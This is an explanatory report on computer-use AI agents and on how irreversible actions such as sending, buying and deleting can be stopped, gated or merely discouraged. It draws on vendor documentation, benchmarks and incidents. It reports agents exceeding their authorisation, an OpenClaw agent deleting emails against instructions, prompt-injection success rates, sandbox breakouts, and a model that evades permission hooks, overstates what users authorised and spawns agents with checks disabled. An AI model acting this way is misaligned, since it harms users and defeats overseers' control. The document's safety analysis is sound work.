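# Irreversible actions by computer-use agents: which can be stopped and which only discouraged

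## How a computer-use agent acts, and what it means to stop it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software roughly as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and pressing keys. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer such models, and developers use them to fill in forms, test websites and compare prices across shops. Because the agent works through the same windows as its user, it can reach nearly everything the user can, including the Send button, the print dialogue and the checkout page. The agent cannot undo some of the actions it can take there. How the agent acts determines whether a designer can prevent such an action or only make it rarer.

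### The loop and its inputs

The model never touches the mouse. An ordinary program, the harness, carries out its clicks and key presses and sends back pictures of the result. (Some writers use the word more broadly. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) applies it to all the software and settings through which a model receives context and produces effects outside itself.)

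Google's *Computer use*, the developer guide for its Gemini models, divides the cycle into four steps. The harness sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed input, such as a click at x = 450, y = 120, on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction regardless of screen size. The harness converts those coordinates into pixels and performs the click. It then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

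When OpenAI returns a proposed input, such as a click, with the status "completed", the model has finished writing the input, but the developer's program (the harness) still has to carry it out. If the harness drops the input, the click does not happen.

The gap is now harder to use. OpenAI's preview version returned one input at a time, but current models often return several at once. Anthropic's equivalent reference for its Claude models, *Computer use tool*, warns that such a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn, so a harness that asks a person for approval has to ask before each input, not once per response. OpenAI now recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, with loops and conditions, that control the screen. The harness then receives a program, so any check on individual clicks has to be built into the environment that runs it.

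Anthropic offers computer-use agents 17 inputs and OpenAI offers nine. Several only let the agent look or wait, such as by taking a screenshot or pausing while a page loads. Agents do most of their work with five inputs.

| Input | What the harness receives | A case where it has an outside effect |
|---|---|---|
| Click | A position, a mouse button, sometimes keys to hold down | The button at that position is Send |
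| Type | A string of text | The page transmits text as it arrives |
| Press a key | The name of a key or combination | Return, in a chat box |
| Scroll | A direction and a distance | Hardly ever |
| Drag | A start and an end position | A file lands in a shared folder |

None of the five means "send" or "buy". They also overlap. For example, Google's typing input has an option to press Enter afterwards, which was on by default in the older Gemini 2.5 version.

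A two-page form for writing to a mailing list might have a Next button at the bottom right of the first page and a Send button in the same spot on the second. The harness receives the same command from the model for either button, a click at x = 880, y = 930. The first click turns the page, but the second sends the message to everyone on the list. *HATS* (2026), a paper on training data for computer-use agents, calls this problem context dependency and gives the example of a "+" button that creates a folder on one screen and adds a contact on another.

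Google's inputs also include an "intent" field, in which the model describes what the click is for. A harness can read this field, but the description comes from the same model whose mistakes the harness is supposed to catch. The model could click Send and describe the click as "continue to the next page". *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, uses the term "irreversibility blindness" for the corresponding failure, in which the agent treats "Confirm Delete" exactly as it treats "Next". The paper does not measure how often this happens.

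An agent that works through a programming interface is easier to restrict than a computer-use agent, because each operation has its own named function. A developer who doesn't want the agent to send mail can give it the functions for reading the inbox and saving drafts, but not the one for sending. Named functions can also be sorted in advance. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated 536 of them by how far an agent could recover from a mistaken call, and classified 115 as irreversible.

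Nothing similar works for a list of screen inputs. Anthropic and Google both let developers switch off individual inputs, including the click, but switching off the click stops the agent from clicking Next as well as Send. The agent can also usually still press both buttons with the keyboard.

A harness can do better if its programmer knows the page. OpenAI publishes a small example with a fictional parcel-pickup page. The harness accepts only screenshots and a left click inside the rectangle of one particular control, and it blocks the page's network requests. It measures the rectangle again at the moment of the click, because the page may have changed since the approval. This is about as tight as a restriction can get. It works because the programmer knew beforehand which click the task needed, but nobody can list the necessary clicks in advance for an agent that runs open-ended errands.

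### Commit points and recovery

The commit point is the input after which an action takes effect outside the agent's control. For an email, it is the click on Send. The agent can rewrite or delete the draft before that click, but afterward a copy is on its way to someone else's server.

*WebOperator* (2025), a system that lets a web agent try actions and undo the bad ones, makes a similar distinction. The agent may freely scroll, open a dropdown or tick a box, because these change only temporary state, but it must be cautious about submitting a form or changing data on a server, which alters persistent state. This distinction is useful, but the type of control doesn't determine whether an input is reversible. On many settings pages, ticking a box takes effect at once. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) is more careful and counts a ticked checkbox as reversible only if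 it hasn't been submitted. A commit point can also come before anyone presses Submit, since OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it.

Some actions have a recovery window, a period after the commit point when the agent or the user can still cancel. Examples are the undo-send delay in a mail program and the hours before a shop packs an order. Canceling within the window can prevent the effect altogether.

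Once the window has closed, people can only compensate or repair. A refund returns the money, but the purchase still took place, and someone had to spend time reversing it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The recipients have then read two messages, and nothing can make them unread the first. The same is true of anything someone saw on a shared screen.

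Waghmare and Sufi turn this into three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or whoever it acts for can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. For email, posts and screen sharing, the third condition is nearly always the one that fails, which is why they class an intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the stored message. Their scale has five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible.

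Payments are harder to classify. Yang and colleagues list a completed financial settlement as irreversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, a purchase would count as compensable if the refund is cheap and certain, and as hard to recover if the refund depends on a shop's staff. The strict definition is more practical for judging an agent's safeguards. It treats an action as irreversible if the agent cannot undo its effects, even if a person or institution can later repair some of them. Under this definition, a purchase that only the merchant can reverse is irreversible.

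Even apparently harmless inputs can be irreversible under this definition. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but in Safari the box was empty. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three. The set-ups differed in more than the browser, so the browser may not be the cause of the different results. They also found that undoing an action can do damage. In all eight trials where a colleague had edited a file after a copy was saved, restoring the copy erased those edits.

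An undo button is therefore a weak reason to let an agent proceed. Yang and colleagues built a system, TaskVM, that labels each completed step as reversible, compensatable or irreversible and, before a rollback, shows the user which effects will remain. It restored the protected earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. Two ordinary agents failed in all of their trials, three for one and five for the other, because they had no restore operation. The samples are small, but even a system built for recovery failed twice on changes that were reversible in principle. For an irreversible action, the control has to work before the commit point.

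### Stopped, gated and discouraged

Designers use the same words for very different safeguards, such as saying the agent "won't" send mail or "can't" spend money. These safeguards can be sorted by whether the effect would occur if the model issued the input for that action now.

An action is *stopped* if its effect would not occur even if the model tried it. OpenAI's parcel example stops every click outside one rectangle. An action is *gated* if code outside the model would hold the input until a check or a person let it through. For example, OpenAI's demonstration booking agent asks for approval before it submits a reservation. An action is at best *discouraged* if its effect would occur when the model tried it. Training may have made the model unlikely to try it, and the developer's instructions may forbid it, but nothing else stands in the way.

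The word "now" matters because the same button can change category during a session. Suppose a user approves one message and ticks a box that allows all later messages on that site. From then on, clicking Send on that site would send the message without another approval, so the agent can only be discouraged from doing it. A gate also works only if code enforces it. Google's service can attach a verdict to a proposed input, such as a demand for confirmation, but the developer's own code has to hold the input back. If that code ignores the verdict, the click goes through.

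Discouragement and stopping also reduce different parts of the risk. Anthropic divides the risk of its own deployments into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown as people give agents more access. Limits on the agent's environment cap that damage. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company therefore argues for fixed limits on files, network and execution, and against relying solely on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards. A gate falls somewhere between discouragement and stopping, because it prevents the effect while it is shut but depends on good judgement about when to open it.

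A control can sit in four places: the model, the harness, the person, or the device, account or outside service that the agent works on. Anthropic uses a different set of four layers: the model, the harness, its tools and the environment. It warns that weaknesses in the other layers can undo good training in the model. A control inside the model can only discourage an action. The harness can block an action or hold it for approval, but unless it reads the structure of the page, it has only coordinates and a screenshot to judge by. A person can approve or refuse an action when the harness waits for an answer, but someone who is only watching the screen will often see the click on Send after it has happened.

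A computer-use agent acts through clicks and key presses, but a mail server receives a distinct request to send a message, whichever click or key press produced it. The server can refuse every such request from an account without permission to send, and a card issuer can decline a charge over the card's limit, however the agent made it. These controls are coarse, since preventing an account from sending to the wrong person usually means preventing it from sending at all.

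### What the system permits and what the user authorised

Most accounts permit far more than any single task requires. An agent in a logged-in browser can do whatever its user can do there, and the website generally has no record of what the user asked the agent to do. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes technical permission from delegation. An action is technically permitted if the platform will not stop it, and access controls enforce that limit. An action is delegated if it is part of work that someone assigned, and in most organisations only process and convention enforce that limit. If *P* is the set of actions the system permits and *D* the smaller set that the instructions assign, a violation is any action that changes something and lies in *P* but outside *D*. When a computer-use agent does this, it is usually called overreach.

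Authorisation has to come from the user. In *Computer use*, an earlier version of its developer guide, OpenAI tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, and that text in web pages, emails and PDF files never does. An agent that mistakes such text for its user's instruction has fallen for a prompt injection, and the account permits the resulting click even though nobody authorised it.

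Agents can also overreach without an attacker. Kanchi put pairs of agents on a simulated platform for releasing software, assigned each its own release, and left each able to cancel the other's jobs. When the options shown to the agent did not list the other's jobs as targets, none of the three models tested interfered, although the tool remained available. When the options did list them, and the agents were competing for reward with the payoff spelled out, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer Claude models, given the same opportunity, did not interfere in any of 100 episodes.

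Kanchi tested those agents with options in text, not on graphical screens. A graphical screen shows options such as Delete, Share and Buy whether or not the task needs them, so if the effect carries over, computer-use agents would be exposed to it constantly.

Keeping an agent within its assignment does not make its actions harmless, either. In a second simulation, where agents handled a queue of security incidents, a monitor that compared each action with the assignment blocked every attempt to interfere with the other agent's incident. An agent could still push the other incident back in the queue by exaggerating the severity of its own, which its assignment allowed. A simpler example from office work is a user who asks an agent to send a client a quotation. The user has authorised the click on Send, even if the agent has typed the wrong price.

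## Rules the model is trained or told to follow

The easiest way to keep an agent from sending a client the wrong quotation is to tell it to show the user the message first. A user can give that instruction in one sentence, a developer can include it in every session, and the company that trains the model can try to train it to be cautious. Such rules can only discourage an action, because they can't stop a click or keystroke once the model has proposed it.

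### How a rule reaches the model

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. Claude learned to refuse malicious instructions this way, according to *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Anthropic's guide to its browser extension. This produces a tendency that can carry over to screens that never appeared in training, rather than a list of forbidden clicks that the harness could look up.

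A system prompt is text that the developer places before the conversation, and the user's instructions come after it. The model reads both, along with the screenshots and the record of its earlier steps. No separate program checks the next click against an instruction such as "do not send", so if the model overlooks or misreads the instruction, the click goes to the harness like any other.

Google gives developers a sample system instruction that tells the model to do all the preparation for an action, such as opening the page, filling in the form and typing the message, and to ask the user only before the last, irreversible click on a button such as Send or Confirm Purchase. If asked to send money, the model should enter the recipient and the amount, then stop. Purchases, emails, social media posts, file sharing and logging in to accounts all require confirmation. For anything outside the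 listed categories, the model should carry on without asking.

Asking for confirmation just before the final click lets the user review a finished form instead of a plan. However, it also leaves the agent one click from the commit point, where a single mistaken input can complete the action. It also requires a separate final click, which is missing in a chat box where typing the message can also send it.

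Google's sample instructions are less strict than their capital letters suggest. They forbid the model to accept terms of service and say it must never try to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, but in both cases they then tell it to ask the user for confirmation before doing so. Google presents the sample as a way for developers to "define and enforce" their own safety boundaries, but those boundaries hold only if the model follows the instructions.

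### What Claude in Chrome prohibits

Claude in Chrome lets Claude operate the user's browser. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* described three modes. In "Manually approve", Claude asks the user before it acts. In "Automatically approve", an automatic review screens each action. In "Skip all approvals", Claude acts without asking, and no automatic review checks its actions.

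A list of prohibited actions applies in every mode. Claude may not make purchases or other financial transactions, create accounts, or delete anything permanently, which includes emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages. It also may not handle sensitive card or identity data, download files from untrusted sources, give investment advice, make trades, modify system files, or carry out instructions found in emails or web content.

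Anthropic does not say what would prevent a purchase in "Skip all approvals". The permissions guide describes such actions as "prohibited" and "blocked" without naming a mechanism. The safety guide lists training, classifiers, permissions, site blocklists and confirmations as protections, but does not connect any of them to the prohibition on purchases.

Some entries are unlikely to be enforced by a purely mechanical block, because ordinary code cannot tell from a click's coordinates that the model is following an instruction it read in an email, or recognise investment advice in a chat reply. *Claude in Chrome*, an unofficial page that reproduces what it presents as the extension's system prompt from December 2025, also suggests this, since its safety rules are written as text addressed to the model and are said to take precedence over the user's requests. The copy is older than the guide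 and may be inaccurate, but until Anthropic documents something stronger, it is safer to treat a purchase in this mode as only discouraged.

Anthropic's two guides also give conflicting rules. The safety guide has a shorter list, which covers investment trading, bypassing CAPTCHAs, entering sensitive data and gathering facial images, but omits purchases, new accounts and deletion. The permissions guide lets Claude enter sensitive information if the user explicitly agrees. The safety guide also says that users remain responsible for purchases Claude makes on their behalf, which suggests that Claude can make them. The rule on purchases differed again when the extension launched as a pilot in August 2025. Claude then needed the user's approval to buy something or publish content, according to Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate*.

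Sending a message is on neither list, nor is it among the actions that need explicit permission in every mode, which are changing permission settings, granting authorisations and entering potentially sensitive information. Anthropic advises users to stay close when Claude sends messages in their name, and holds them responsible for whatever it sends. In the documented design, then, if a user chooses "Skip all approvals", nothing stops a message from reaching the recipient once the model clicks Send.

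### The OpenClaw inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, said that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, had deleted hundreds of her emails after she told it to wait. She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her account of what went wrong.

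A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. When a long session fills the window, the harness compresses the earlier material, a process called compaction, and the model continues from the shortened version. Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait.

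The weeks of good behaviour were weak evidence because the test inbox never created the condition that made the rule fail. An instruction to wait works only if it stays in the model's context at every step until the user answers, whereas a mail account that blocks deletions does so however long the session runs.

Yue was not certain that compaction was the whole explanation. She had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but wondered whether she had missed one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence that the rule was in the model's context during the deletions, because her question restated the rule and the model could have given the same answer either way.

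She could not stop the agent from her phone either, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. This worked because it cut off the program that carried out the model's actions, but by then it was too late for hundreds of emails. The agent apologised and wrote the requirement for approval into its memory as a "hard rule". A stored rule may survive compaction better than a sentence in the chat, but it still works only if the model follows it.

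### How often agents exceed their instructions

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions, and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel, shopping and finance. For each task, they specified the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum to diagnose an error but may not post there from the user's account.

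The researchers deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible, so only the agent's own restraint could prevent them. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but never volunteered what the limit was. The researchers tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, and the agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. This paper is the source of the 19.2% figure that SmarterArticles reported in November 2026.

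The lowest overreach rate for any combination was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at the same setting. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Competence also made almost no difference, as 19.1% of runs that completed the task included overreach.

Zhang and colleagues used 87 pairs of tasks to compare malicious text planted in the agent's surroundings with everyday pressures, such as a vaguely worded request or something tempting next to the assigned work. Every model overreached more often under everyday pressures, although the difference for GLM 5.3 could be due to chance.

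| Model | Overreach under everyday pressure | Overreach with malicious text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.1% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.7% | 24.9% |
| All four | 23.5% | 17.6% |

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The difference remained after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking reduced overreach, because agents may be more likely to ask when the limit is easier to notice. How often models asked ranged from 8.3% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Claude Sonnet 5.

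The tasks are based on known failures, and many include a pressure chosen to provoke one, so 19.2% should not be read as the chance that an agent will overreach on an ordinary errand. The agents worked through named tools and a command line, not by clicking on a screen. The count is probably incomplete, though, because it includes only the actions that the researchers had listed beforehand for each task.

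### Ordinary requests that end in harm

Two tests on graphical screens show a related weakness. In both, the user's request is harmless, but a file or page the agent opens while carrying it out contains something harmful.

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, built 90 such tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. In one, the user asks the agent to copy the contents of a text file into a comment on someone's post, but the file contains a death threat. In another, the user wants to share an agenda with colleagues, but the document contains private notes. Other tasks leave out a detail, such as an email address or the amount of a transfer, and agents sometimes invent it.

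Across nine models, the agents showed an intention to continue regardless in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3%. The completion rate is the better measure of damage, but it makes weak models look safer than they are. Llama-3.2-11B completed the undesired action in only 17.7% of tasks, mostly because it was bad at operating the computer.

When Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to consider safety, feasibility and context, the share of tasks in which the agents pressed on fell from 80.8% to 65.2%. Telling them to pause and reflect before acting brought it to 61.4%. The improvement is worth having because a developer only has to add a paragraph of instructions, but the agents still pressed on in well over half of the tasks.

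*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 300 tasks. The researchers counted only concrete harm, such as submitting the user's details on a fraudulent login page, but not opening the page. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of tasks, and most of the other agents exceeded 90%. These rates are high partly because the researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any attempt ended in harm.

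Agents refused far more often when the researchers rewrote the requests to make the malicious purpose explicit. With innocent wording, agents usually refused in the first few steps or not at all. This timing matters more here than the exact refusal rate, because irreversible actions such as clicking Send tend to come at the end of a task, when agents rarely refuse. The problem was worse when the work was split among several models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 92.7% in such a system, where the model operating the screen received only fragments of the job and could not reconstruct its purpose.

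Both tests used 2025 models, and newer models do better on comparable evaluations. The tests still show how a refusal can fail even when the user means well and no attacker has instructed the agent.

### Prompt injection

To resist a prompt injection, the model has to distinguish planted text from the user's request, although both reach it as input to the same network. Anthropic points out that browser agents are especially exposed because any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry such text, and because the agent can do so much once misled. The model therefore has to apply the rule "only the user can authorise an action" while an attacker is trying to make it break that rule.

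Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, reports a test in which the security firm Gray Swan replayed 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. The attacker aimed to cause an irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. Given 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 1.0% of cases overall. That rate was 4.1% when the agent worked through a graphical screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for agents using named tools.

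The strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that the comparison is imperfect because the other developers' public services may include extra safeguards. Anthropic's own models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, but with its general blocking classifiers on.

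These rates depend on the attacks as well as the model, so a low rate against one set of attacks is limited evidence of how the model will do against later ones. In July 2026 The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test. By September the same model's rate was 4.8%, on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

They also don't account for scale. Anthropic observes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the 0.1% success rate held for each agent that read it, the attacker could expect about one success without targeting anyone in particular.

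Attack success rates have nonetheless fallen sharply. In August 2025, 23.6% of test attacks on Anthropic's browser extension succeeded, and new safeguards cut that to 11.2%. The safety guide now gives a rate below 0.08% for the extension running Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Those product figures include the effect of automatic screening of what the model reads and does, so they overstate how well the model resists attacks on its own. Google likewise sells developers a detector for injected text, which is off by default.

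Newer models are not always more resistant to attack. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical system succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Anthropic later found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, until the company added safeguards, so a user who relies on the model's restraint has to test it again with every new version.

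### The case for training

Unlike a list of rules, training can affect what the agent does on a page that nobody anticipated. An account permission can block all email, but it cannot detect private notes in an attachment. A spending limit does not stop the agent from buying the wrong size of shoe. When the user wants the action but the agent makes a mistake in carrying it out, good judgement by the model is often the first protection available, and sometimes the only one.

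That judgement has improved quickly. On OpenAI's internal test of computer use, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra, according to the developer site Tenten. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. In a separate test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

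Anthropic's models show a similar drop. The company tested them on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), and they could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These tests concern boundaries in computer systems more than emails or purchases, but they suggest that models can learn restraint.

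However, a model may behave better in a test than in real use. Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A falling error rate also has to be weighed against the number of tasks. If an agent wrongly sends a message once in 10,000 tasks, a company that gives it 50,000 tasks a month should expect five such messages, and the recipients will have read them. That rate would hardly matter for mistaken edits to a private draft, but sending a confidential contract to a competitor even once may be unacceptable.

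A model that breaks its rules can also undermine the other controls, and a permission check that an agent can switch off only discourages an action. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, the code that allows or refuses an action before it runs. Sometimes it did so by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched further agents with permission checks disabled. These behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

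## Automatic checks between the model and the screen

An automatic check runs outside the model and evaluates each proposed action before the harness carries it out. If the harness enforces the result, it gates flagged actions even when the model doesn't follow its instructions. Any action that the check fails to recognise still goes through.

### One click through Google's interface

Suppose a user asks an agent built on Google's Gemini to email meeting notes to a colleague. The agent fills in the message, then proposes a click at x = 880, y = 930 with the stated intent "Click Send to deliver the notes". A safety system on Google's side assesses the proposed click and can attach a decision to allow it, require the user's confirmation or block it.

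A demand for confirmation comes with a short explanation for the user. If the user agrees, the harness performs the click and sends an acknowledgement with the next screenshot. If the user refuses, the harness doesn't perform the click. When an action is blocked, Google expects the developer's program to stop or handle the interruption in some other way. All of this depends on code the developer has to write.

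That code is easy to leave out, as Google's own samples show. The main loop in its guide carries out every input without checking the verdict. A later snippet does read the verdict, but the function that should ask the user is a placeholder that only prints the explanation and returns "continue", with a comment mentioning "terminate" as the alternative. A developer who pasted it in unchanged would have an agent that prints a warning, clicks Send and reports to Google that the user agreed. The snippet also doesn't distinguish a blocked action from one that needs confirmation.

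The safety system uses seven policy categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, shop checkouts, regulated goods |
| Sensitive data modification | Changes to health, financial or government records |
| Communication tool | Emails, chat messages and drafts |
| Account creation | Registering on websites |
| Data modification | Changing files, sharing data, deleting stored data |
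| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service and binding contracts |

The list does not include printing, screen sharing or public posts, although the system may flag some of these under a broader category. Developers can turn some categories off. Google's example disables "data modification" so that an agent can archive old log files without interruption. That category also covers sharing and deletion, so turning it off removes those checks too.

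The separate detector for injected text, which is off by default, blocks execution when it finds hidden instructions in a screenshot. It would not catch an agent that picked the wrong recipient without being prompted by injected text. Google's guide gives no error rates for the detector or for the seven categories.

### What a checker can see

A checker can use the click coordinates, the screenshot, the model's stated intent and, if the harness collects it, the structure of the page. Browsers and most desktop programs provide that structure as an accessibility tree, a text description of buttons and fields intended mainly for screen readers. The harness can use this tree to translate "click at 880, 930" into "click on the button named Send". The checker has to predict the action's effect, because none of this information includes it.

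A button's label can make an action seem more or less consequential than it is. A button marked "Continue" may place an order, while "Checkout" often only opens the page for placing one. Osaurus, a Mac program with an experimental computer-use feature, uses labels to help sort actions into reading, navigating, editing and consequential ones. A button labelled Send, Delete or Purchase always counts as consequential, and the program's classifier can raise a rating but never lower one. A plain OK or Save, or a button with only an icon, counts as at least an edit.

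By default, Osaurus asks the user before edits and consequential actions, so a consequential button wrongly rated as an edit still triggers a prompt. In its "Trusted" setting, edits run without a prompt. A paper-plane icon rated as an edit could then send a message without the user being asked, unless something else had raised its rating.

The Enter key is harder to judge than a button because its effect depends on where the keyboard focus is. It can add a line to a document, send a chat message or submit a web form. The accessibility tree usually records the focus, but in a screenshot the only sign may be a thin cursor. Google's typing input can also add an Enter, which a checker would miss if it treated all typing as harmless.

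A checker can also miss things when the model sends inputs in batches. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for the speed of computer-use agents, accepts several inputs at once and runs them in order. Google's sample loop carries out everything in a response before it takes the next screenshot. If the first click opens a dialogue and the second presses a button in it, a checker that reviewed the batch beforehand has no screenshot of that button. The harness can take a new screenshot and check again before each input, but this loses much of the speed that batching was meant to gain.

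Sometimes the decisive evidence is on an earlier screen. *SEAM* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers recreated an agent's exact situation on the final review page, then either let it continue or first asked it to answer "submit" or "stop". Asking reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and legitimate completions by less than 3. It made almost no difference when the agent had read the decisive evidence several steps earlier, in the email containing the request. A separate checker that receives only the latest screenshot would have even less information, because it would not have seen the email at all.

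### Screens that change before the click

A verdict applies to the screen in the screenshot, and the screen may look different by the time the click arrives. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four timing failures:

- *Missed*: a relevant change comes and goes before the agent observes it.
- *Stale*: the agent acts on an old screenshot although a newer one is available.
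- *Invalidated*: the action is right when the agent commits to it, but the screen changes before the program receives it.
- *Late*: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

In one of Chen and Wang's tests, a banner appeared two seconds after the page and pushed a button to a new position. Clicks aimed at the original position failed in all 100 trials. When the controlling program updated the position from a newer screenshot, the click succeeded in all 100. They measured only whether the click hit its target, but on a real page, a click at the old position would land on whatever was there now, possibly another button.

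An automatic check can make this problem worse, because the screen can change while a second model runs. In Chen and Wang's tests, starting again from a new screenshot worked in 98 or 99 of 100 trials when the screen changed once and then stayed still, but it failed every time when a target kept moving quickly. Updating the target's position took about a thousandth of a second, but the researchers had to write a separate update method for each kind of task.

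For an irreversible click, the safest order is to get the verdict on the click first, then have ordinary code confirm, immediately before clicking, that the approved control is still under the pointer. OpenAI's parcel-pickup example does this by measuring the button's rectangle again. The user may also change the goal in the meantime. The TaskVM system built by Yang and colleagues numbers each version of the task, and if the user revises the goal while the model is deciding, TaskVM discards the outdated proposal before the harness can carry it out.

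### Removing inputs and listing sites

Some controls remove a type of action instead of judging each action individually. A developer can remove the click from Gemini's inputs, for example, but the agent still has the keyboard and, in the browser version, the double-click and separate commands for pressing and releasing the mouse button. To keep the agent from operating any button, the developer would have to remove all of these, along with the option to press Enter after typing. The agent could still look, scroll and open web addresses, which is enough for some research tasks but not for filling in a form. Even opening an address can have an effect, as with some one-click unsubscribe links.

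The harness should also reject any input the developer has removed from the list offered to the model. Google's sample loop carries out any click it receives, even if the developer has removed clicking from that list.

Site lists restrict which websites an agent may visit. Google suggests starting with a blocklist but regards an allowlist as more secure. Anthropic lets administrators on its Team and Enterprise plans set both for Claude in Chrome, and users' own permissions do not override a blocked site. An allowlist enforced by code outside the model stops purchases from unlisted shops, at least through the browser it controls, because the agent can't reach those shops.

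However, a site list cannot allow reading on a site while blocking sending. A webmail service shows the inbox and the Send button at the same domain, so an agent allowed to open the site to read messages can also send them. Listing individual pages instead of whole sites rarely helps, because many web applications open the compose window without loading a new page. A developer could block the network request that sends a message, but would need to know how the service works internally and keep up with its changes.

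The "Always allow actions on this site" option in Claude in Chrome gives Claude standing permission to act on a site. Anthropic warns that Claude may then take unintended actions there. Claude still asks before a few protected actions, such as downloading a file, but not before sending a message.

### A second model as reviewer

In Claude's automatic mode, a second model reviews each action. In the browser, it checks for problems such as data theft and prompt injection, and it blocks anything it classifies as unsafe. Claude then tries a safer route or asks the user. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that this mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

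Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewer in its coding agent, which works mostly through typed commands and named tools. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags the action, the reviewer considers the same material again, reasoning step by step. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into approving an action, and the files and pages because they might contain injected instructions.

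This works for commands because a reviewer can usually tell from a command's text what it will do. A reviewer can't tell what "Click at 880, 930" will do without the screenshot, and Anthropic withholds that sort of material from the reviewer. Neither of Anthropic's two articles on automatic mode explains how the browser version handles this problem. To judge a click, a reviewer needs either the screenshot, which may contain text planted by an attacker, or a reliable description of the button from the harness.

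Anthropic tested the coding reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. An office agent could make the same mistake with "deal with these invoices", which may not mean "pay them".

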